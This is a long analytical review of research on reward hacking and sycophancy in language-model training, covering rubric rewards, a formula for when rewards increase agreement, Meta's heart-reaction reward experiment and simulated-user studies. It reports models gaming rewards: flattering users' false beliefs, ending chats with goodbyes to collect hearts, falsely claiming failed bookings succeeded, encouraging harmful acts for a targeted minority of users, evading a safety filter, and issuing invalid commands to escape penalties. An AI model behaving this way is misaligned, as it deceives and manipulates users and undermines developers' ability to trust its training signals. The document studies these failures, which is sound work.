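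A rubric reward can fail because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three frontier models regrade the answers using the same rubrics.

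Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria that the model had newly earned credit for at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Typically the verifier had given credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim that the answer only implied. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, regrading answers with a stronger judge every 20 training steps.

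These checks need a better judge than the one used in training, which a developer may not have or be able to afford. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. The likelihoods with and without the rubric should converge as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak verifier, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem.

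### The limits of a gold model

A gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues print answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten sampled answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 30,000, the proxy picked a wrong answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which counted as an improvement in the experiment because the gold model scored it 0.55. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of chance errors like this one, but it can't remove a bias that the gold model and the proxy share.

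The same problem occurs with better verifiers. When Mahmoud and colleagues used their stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Gao's curves describe a proxy reward model diverging from the judgements it was trained to predict. But users liked the April GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B test, so a gold model built from their ratings would probably have scored it as a success, with no drop in score to reveal the problem.

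None of these experiments adds one reward signal to another, so they can't test whether an additional signal weakens a primary one. Rubrics come closest, because each criterion is in effect a small signal with its own weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) grouped criteria by the quality they measured and found that some qualities steadily declined as the total score rose. Training favoured the qualities that many criteria covered. Suppose six criteria reward extra detail and one rewards brevity, all with the same weight. A long answer that meets only the six detail criteria scores 6 out of 7, and a short one that meets only the brevity criterion scores 1. Adding more criteria for detail would widen that gap even if the weight on brevity stayed the same.

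## When a reward favours agreement

The gold-model experiments measure overall quality, so they can't show which behaviours become more common as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues study one behaviour, agreeing with a user's false belief, and work out when training on a reward will increase it.

Their analysis uses the exact solution to the training objective:

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

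Here r is the response's score, β is the optimisation pressure and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common only if the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses is greater than Z.

### The condition for more agreement

One prompt in the paper asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user adds that they think the answer is yes. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses this belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of A is the model's rate of agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that

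change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance here is over the starting model's responses, so a developer could estimate it before training by sampling responses to each prompt, scoring them, and labelling whether each one agrees with the user.

When β is small, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses)

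where p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree. Under light optimisation, then, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. A model that almost always corrects the user will hardly change, even if the reward favours agreement.

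A developer who compares only average scores can approve a reward that increases agreement under strong optimisation. To use invented numbers, suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreeing responses then average only 0.3. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, training with β = 0.5 lowers that to 26%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 71%, because the weight e^(βr) strongly favours the few agreeing responses that score 3.

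A similar rule describes best-of-N sampling exactly. It replaces the weight e^(βr) with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest-scoring responses, and sycophancy rises if agreeing responses are over-represented among them.

### From raters' choices to the reward

When a learned reward favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the comparisons used to train it. The bias has to come from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because a rater's choice between two responses that both correct the user gives no direct information about whether agreement is good.

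For each such pair, we can take the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the agreeing response. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the average of these logarithms over all the pairs equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. For example, if raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair, the reward model will score agreement log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher.

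A reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is dangerous. The average log-odds of picking the agreeing response is then about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

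Raters' real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and the paper includes a case where raters favour agreement but the fitted reward does the opposite. The raters' bias is sure to carry over to the fitted reward only if it is large compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

A rater might favour agreement because it feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, or because the rater holds the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this shared-belief effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' judgements, but they don't test this. If they are right, this is a concern for anyone training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

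### Do people reward agreement?

Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Fortune (2026) quotes their conclusion that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". The qualifier "in part" is needed because a controlled association in comparison data doesn't establish how much of a trained model's sycophancy the comparisons caused.

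In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned sycophancy at random to test how people respond to it. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which is broader than agreeing with a false fact and includes approving of what the user has done.

In a comparison of 11 models with human advisers, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one case that The Decoder describes, the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply said that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

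Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants who got the approving replies rated them about 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions and reported 6 to 9% more trust. After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving chatbot considered themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. So a developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward replies that left people less willing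 to make amends.

Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and they described the disapproving one this way about as often, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This makes the problem harder to fix by asking raters to mark down flattery, because many of them may not notice it.

However, according to the preprint, the researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned. A tactful correction might have scored much closer to the approving reply, but the study doesn't show how close, because it had no neutral condition. The researchers explain this omission by saying that people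 often read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

The study also measured what people said they would do, and each participant saw only one kind of reply, so it did not record head-to-head choices like those used to train a reward model. In a letter to *Science*, a reader named Meng raised further questions, including whether making a chatbot less sycophantic would make it seem less empathetic. In their reply, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the researchers concede that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison. That weakens the 49% figure more than it weakens the ratings, which come from comparing participants with one another.

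### Testing reward models

Human bias affects training only if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues checked whether three public reward models had learned it. The models ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from a set of factual questions that Sharma's team had adapted to include pressure from the user, who either suggests an answer or challenges the first answer with "Are you sure?"

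For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing responses when told to support the user's stance and 64 correcting ones when told to put accuracy first. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the correcting ones. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

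The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. But the prompts were mostly quiz questions with known answers, where one would expect correction to score well. The figure may be quite different for the prompts that caused problems in GPT-4o, such as requests for comments on a business idea.

Style could also account for some of the gap. A model told to support the user tends to write more encouragingly, and a reward model may score encouragement highly whether or not it comes with agreement. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or for how positive the wording was. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so the user has made no mistake for the model to correct.

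Next, they tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, the model became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

This result is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. Selecting on a score that favours agreement will select agreement. More usefully, a gap measured on one model's instructed responses predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses. A developer could use the gap as a warning, at least for light optimisation.

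The researchers also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. That fits their account but doesn't follow from the 30 to 40% figure. Sycophancy could rise overall even if correction scored higher on most prompts, either because the score gaps were larger on prompts where agreement scored higher or because the model had trained on a different reward.

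The researchers say their theory assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation. In practice, over-optimisation could strengthen or reverse the predicted change.

### Sycophancy before reward training

The starting rate of agreement matters as well as the reward gap, and it can be high before training uses any reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

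*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models and found that giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every version that had gone through later training. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that their pretrained models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78% of cases. The two teams prompted and scored the models differently, and pretrained models are awkward to test in conversation because they tend to continue the text with more questions. Still, both sets of results suggest that the example answers used in fine-tuning deserve more attention.

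The mixed effect of preference training is compatible with Shapira's theory, since a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others could move the overall rate either way. One result for OLMo 3, one of the open models, is harder to explain. Its score on a test of whether it echoes users' opinions rose by only about 2 points in preference training, then by nearly 12 in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The e^(βr) formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't account for training on one kind of question changing the answers to another.

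Neither team studied a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their findings are mainly about where sycophancy begins, whereas the April GPT-4o update raises the question of why a model already in use got worse.

### Adding a signal that favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single reward, but their formula requires only a total score for each response, so it also applies to a weighted sum of signals. The following example, which is not from their paper, uses two signals and invented numbers.

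Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and β = 2. The primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores agreeing responses 1.0 point lower than correcting ones. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and training changes them to

new odds = starting odds × e^(β × net gap)

The net gap is the combined score of an agreeing response minus that of a correcting one. With the primary signal alone, the gap is −1.0, so the multiplier is e^(−2), or 0.14. The odds of agreement fall to 0.058, so the primary signal restrains sycophancy well, with the model agreeing about 5% of the time.

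Now the developer adds a signal based on user reactions, which scores agreeing responses 1.5 points higher.

| Weight of user signal | Weight of primary signal | Net gap | Odds multiplier | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.61 | 21% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 2.72 | 54% |

The primary signal still scores agreement one point lower in every row, and its weight stays the same. But its effect on the trained model shrinks as the user signal's weight increases, and when that weight reaches 2/3, the two signals cancel exactly.

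Beyond that point, harder training increases agreement instead of reducing it. Doubling β to 4 lowers agreement from 21% to 14% when the user signal's weight is 0.5, but raises it from 54% to 76% when the weight is 1. Someone who had seen more training make the model more candid in earlier runs would wrongly expect the same here.

The starting rate also makes a large difference. If the original model had agreed with the false belief only 3% of the time, the last row of the table would end at 8% instead of 54%. A company that builds each update on an already somewhat sycophantic model has less room for error when it chooses rewards.

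The odds formula assumes that combined scores don't vary among the agreeing responses to the prompt, or among the correcting ones. If they do, the developer has to compare each group's average of e^(βr), and a few very high scores can change the result. The formula also assumes three conditions, none of which practical training meets perfectly: training reaches the exact solution, β stays fixed, and the algorithm adds the weighted scores without rescaling them.

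The cancellation itself needs fewer assumptions. For small β, the change in agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and the combined score, and covariances add:

Cov(A, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) = w₁ Cov(A, r₁) + w₂ Cov(A, r₂)

If the primary signal's term is negative and the user signal's is positive, light training raises agreement when the user signal's term is larger in magnitude, and otherwise lowers it. This holds however much the responses within each group vary in score.

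### Three changes that look harmless

By the same arithmetic, several changes can do more damage together than separate tests would suggest. The starting rate is still 30%, with β = 2 and a primary signal gap of −1.0. The developer considers three changes, each of which adds 0.4 to the score of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones.

With any one of the changes, the net gap is −0.6. The odds multiplier is e^(−1.2), or 0.30, and the model agrees about 11% of the time. That is worse than the 5% with none of them but still far below the starting model's 30%, and a team that saw some other benefit might well accept it. Agreement reaches 22% with two of the changes and 39% with all three, which bring the net gap to +0.2.

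Each change alone had raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. Adding three such increases to the original 5%, the developer would expect about 23%, well below the actual figure. Each change adds the same 0.4 to the reward regardless of the others. The extra agreement comes from the exponential, which makes each change multiply the odds by about 2.2, and doubling the odds adds more percentage points at 20% than at 5%.

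This example may explain why, as OpenAI stated, each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself. Three modest pushes towards agreement could together have overcome the primary signal. But the example doesn't show that this happened. A single large push that the separate tests missed would also fit the statement, and the effects of fresher data and memory are hard to represent as score gaps that can be added together.

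A developer who measured sycophancy could avoid the mistake by adding changes in log-odds rather than percentage points. Going from 5% to 11% adds about 0.8 to the log-odds, and three such steps give the correct figure of 39%. This works only if the effects add inside the exponential, so the developer would still need to test the combined model.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. They consider every model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. From these they select the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that only one model fits this description, and that training reaches it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of each response that agrees with a false belief:

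λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. The penalty is zero if training would not have increased agreement even without it.

If all the responses in each group score the same and the net gap is positive, λ equals the net gap. In the example where agreement reached 54%, the net gap was 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 cancels it, so the odds multiplier becomes 1 and agreement returns to 30%.

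The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing responses by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking within that group or among the correcting responses. If the user signal also rewards clear explanations, training will still favour a clear correction over a muddled one, a benefit that would be lost by removing the signal altogether.

But the penalty only brings agreement back to the starting model's rate. Agreement was 5% with the primary signal alone, and returning to that rate would take a penalty of 1.5, enough to cancel the user signal's entire bias towards agreement. A guarantee that training won't increase sycophancy is of little use if the starting model was already too sycophantic.

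The formula gives a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, set so that agreement doesn't rise on average. This penalty would be too small for some prompts and too large for others.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The minimal penalty has not yet been tried in training, so it is not known whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

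Any version depends on a detector that identifies responses that agree with the user. Blunt agreement is easy to spot, but a response can also endorse a belief by selecting facts that favour it or by building on it without comment. Suppose that in the 54% example the detector catches only three in five of the starting model's agreeing responses. With a penalty of 0.5, the overall rate of agreement after training is still 42%. Subtle agreement, which the detector misses, grows from 12% of all responses to 27%, while blunt agreement falls from 18% to 15%.

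A larger penalty wouldn't solve this. Even if it eliminated every response the detector caught, the model would still agree 32% of the time, slightly more than before training, and all of that agreement would be subtle. The detector is a proxy, and optimising against it favours sycophancy it misses. The same risk applies to any reward meant to discourage sycophancy, including the one OpenAI later used for GPT-5.

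The detector also must not flag honest agreement, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues therefore apply their penalty only to prompts that contain a false belief. The developer can look up the answer to a quiz question, but if the prompt is a business plan or one side of a quarrel, someone first has to decide what the user has got wrong.

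## Training on user reactions

The closest published counterpart to the GPT-4o case is an experiment at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a third signal, based on users' heart reactions, to two existing ones without changing the existing weights, and tested the resulting models on people using the Meta AI chatbot. They published the signal weights and how the models' scores on each signal changed, while OpenAI has published neither for its April update.

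### From hearts to a reward

People using Meta AI can press and hold a reply to leave an emoji. The researchers compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots probably send more hearts and stay longer. The researchers chose hearts, which they call Love reactions.

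Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. To build a reward model, the researchers assembled a million examples and over-sampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict, from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation, whether the user had sent a heart. Given two new replies, one with a heart and one without, this Love model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, although most satisfied users presumably send nothing.

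The Love model tended to give proper refusals low scores, because users seldom send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers left most of the data as it was and relied on the safety signal to compensate. Their design therefore needed an existing signal to restrain the additional one, much as OpenAI says its primary signal had restrained sycophancy.

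Both existing signals came from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The helpfulness model had 70 billion parameters and covered general conversation, instructions and reasoning. The safety model had 8 billion and learned from prompts written to draw out harmful answers.

### Three versions of one chatbot

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They weighted the Love signal at 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

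Each signal had its own set of prompts. For example, the Love model scored replies to messages from real users, while the safety model scored replies to hostile requests. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and Meta trained it towards the one that scored highest on that set's signal, with a KL penalty to limit the change. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

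| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts in the baseline group. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from under 1% to about 19% for the moderate version, and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, the aggressive version's 28% gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

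Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

In Meta's experiment, the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, although the weight on helpfulness stayed the same. OpenAI inferred that something similar had happened to its primary signal, whereas Meta measured the drop and reported the weights.

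### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each further line.

Han and colleagues traced this habit to the data behind the Love model. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, when the chatbot is also saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The Love model correctly learned that goodbyes predict hearts, but in the original conversations the end of the chat had prompted both. Once training rewarded the chatbot for a high Love score, it began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

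Both versions trained on the Love signal also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users tend to send hearts when a conversation is ending, and a reply that ends with a question like "What's on your mind?" keeps it going.

The moderate version's smaller weight made the reward hacking less conspicuous but did not prevent it. The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But about 60% of the rise in "bye" had already happened in the moderate version, and so had the loss of follow-up questions. In one of the paper's comparisons with the baseline, the moderate version answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

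Early goodbyes could also have inflated the A/B result, which was measured in hearts per prompt. Suppose a user normally sends ten prompts and gives the last reply a heart. If the chatbot says goodbye after eight, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, although the user gave one heart in both cases.

The separate prompt sets may have made the hack easier. A goodbye in answer to gibberish would probably score badly for helpfulness, but only the Love model scored responses to prompts in the Love set. The helpfulness signal could discourage goodbyes there only through habits the chatbot had learned on other prompts. For future work, the researchers suggest optimising the Love score only if the helpfulness score stays high.

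### A shared optimisation budget

Han and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to a shared budget, similar to the one Lambert describes, where whatever goes towards earning hearts is unavailable for helpfulness or safety. They consider some trade-off unavoidable "given a constant optimization budget", but they don't define the budget precisely.

A simplified example shows how sharing can cost something even when the signals don't conflict. Suppose all three signals score every response, and their scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread σ. If training may use a KL divergence of K, the best it can do for the weighted sum raises the average score on signal i by

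σ √(2K) × wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, training raises helpfulness by 0.92 × σ√(2K). Adding Love at a weight of 0.1 lowers the coefficient to 0.91, and a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 0.86. The larger weight therefore reduces the gain in helpfulness by about 7%, even though a response doesn't have to be less helpful to get a Love reaction.

This depends on K being fixed. If the developer fixes β instead, helpfulness gains the same amount with or without the Love signal, and the KL divergence grows. So the budget explanation works only if something limits the total change. In Meta's experiment, the limit could have been the number of training steps, or having only four replies per prompt to select from. If the weights set each signal's share of the training, helpfulness's share fell from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version.

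Sharing probably isn't the whole cause. If it were, safety violations should have kept rising with the weight on Love, but they rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and no further in the aggressive one. Love and safety scores were also negatively correlated, which points to a direct conflict between them. An unwanted goodbye is unhelpful in itself, however much the model is trained on helpfulness.

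Meta could have separated the two causes, sharing the budget and conflict between signals, by giving the same weight of 0.3 to a harmless third signal, such as a reward for British spelling. Any fall in helpfulness would then have come from sharing alone. The distinction matters because a larger budget would make up for sharing but could make a conflict worse.

### Whether helpfulness and safety held up

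The paper claims in its introduction up to 28% more Love reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and makes a similar claim in its conclusion. In the abstract, it says only that the objectives need balancing. The 28% gain came from the aggressive version, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The claim fits the moderate version better, but that version gained only 9.7%, and its safety violations also rose.

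The 16% fall is hard to interpret because only the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding ten points to every score would shrink the fall to about 2% but leave the gap at 0.25 points, so the gap is more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. These percentages are rough because they treat an average gap as if it applied to every prompt, but the loss of helpfulness appears modest.

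The helpfulness scores also came from a reward model rather than from people, so they could reflect users' annoyance at the chatbot ending the conversation early only if annotators had marked such replies down.

The experiment did not measure sycophancy. Its closest measure was a sentiment classifier, which found a more positive tone. This is some cause for concern, because *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the prompt included a user's belief. The Love model is poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so it would do little to discourage such errors. But a cheerful reply can still correct a user, and nobody has published a test of whether the heart-trained versions corrected users less often. Meta's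 results support OpenAI's claim that an added signal can weaken an existing one, but not the further claim that the added signal caused sycophancy.

### Using the same score to approve a release

Meta's researchers also propose using the Love score to help decide whether to release a model. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared each version's average Love score on 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts recorded in an A/B test, and found a correlation of 0.95. They conclude that Meta could use a low Love score to block a model that users would like less, provided that it also checks helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety, because the Love score mainly captures positive tone.

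None of those ten versions had been optimised directly for hearts, so the correlation among them is weak evidence about a model trained to raise the score, which may do so by saying goodbye. The aggressive version had the highest Love score of the three and would pass this check easily, so only the other checks could stop it. OpenAI had a similar problem when it relied on A/B tests that counted thumbs-up.

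### Simulated users who reward harm

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if developers trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models simulated the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on those ratings over several rounds, using a method that needs only separate good and bad examples, not pairs.

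One group of simulated users asked the model to book travel. The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that, and they gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Another group told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and rewarded replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them. It had already been through safety training and rarely wrote such replies at first, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

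Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sound advice. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which at first portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

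This model scored the same on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training. A benchmark that averages over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that only a few users trigger. The sycophancy evaluations OpenAI promised after the April update could miss it too, unless some of their prompts come from the kinds of users who reward flattery.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to give harmful feedback, so the experiment shows the effects of training on such feedback but not how common it is. They say that one of their four settings, in which users ask for advice on risky choices, is unrealistic.

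Later evidence from real conversations suggests that such users exist but are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or overriding their values. Anthropic says roughly one conversation in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the subject, had the potential for severe harm of this kind. According to The Decoder, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average, although the pattern reversed in some cases. It is unknown whether training would still single out users that rare.

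### Adding a counterweight

Williams and colleagues first tried to counter the harmful behaviour by mixing publicly available safety data into the training. Even when that data made up 75% of the total, the therapy model remained about as harmful as before. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The safety examples came from other kinds of conversation, which may be why they had so little effect. When a user asked the therapy chatbot to approve of drug use, the only feedback on its reply was the user's thumbs-up, so safety data could make up most of the training and still have almost no influence on that reply. The same problem may have affected Meta's experiment, where the helpfulness model didn't score replies to prompts in the Love set.

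Next, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This filter acted on the replies that users were rewarding, and it worked better. They tried four versions, including one that used rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them, but none was clearly best in every setting.

In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided both a bad rating and the veto. It also seems harder for a developer to notice than a lie about a booking, which comes to light when the traveller has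 no ticket.

Discarding bad examples from training can also create a loophole. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model Composer on reactions from live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

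Instructions to stay truthful may not be enough either. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave models such instructions while optimising them for the approval of simulated audiences. On social media tasks, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

### What developers did next

By March 2026, Meta had reported on another product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built models to predict thumbs-up and other reactions, but concluded that the models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

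One of their reasons closely matches the "bye" hack. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The researchers compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy, though wishing someone good night differs from endorsing a false belief. They also found that users often give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore gives a higher score to a long answer than to a useful question. This could help explain why Meta's earlier chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions.

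The reward at Cursor had the opposite effect. Part of it depended on the code edits Composer made, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Neither company's signal could distinguish appropriate questions from those that avoided the task.

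Nie and colleagues now use annotators' preferences as the main reward, and use predicted user reactions only as extra scores when choosing example answers for fine-tuning. They made this choice partly because the twelfth version of their model failed. The reward model for user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but in the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a very high win rate as a warning and aims to keep it below 65%. One bad release is weak evidence for that particular limit, but stopping early is sensible when very high scores are known to be unreliable.

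They also found that a habit can spread without being rewarded. When they hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who sees a strange habit emerge in training therefore can't assume that it raises the reward. The evidence that the Love signal encouraged "bye" is stronger, because the researchers found the link between "bye" and hearts in the data itself.

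Additional signals can also help. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of them. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, such as gaining an insight, complaining or coming back days later. They then used best-of-N to pick replies for simulated users, scoring candidates by different combinations of these predictions.

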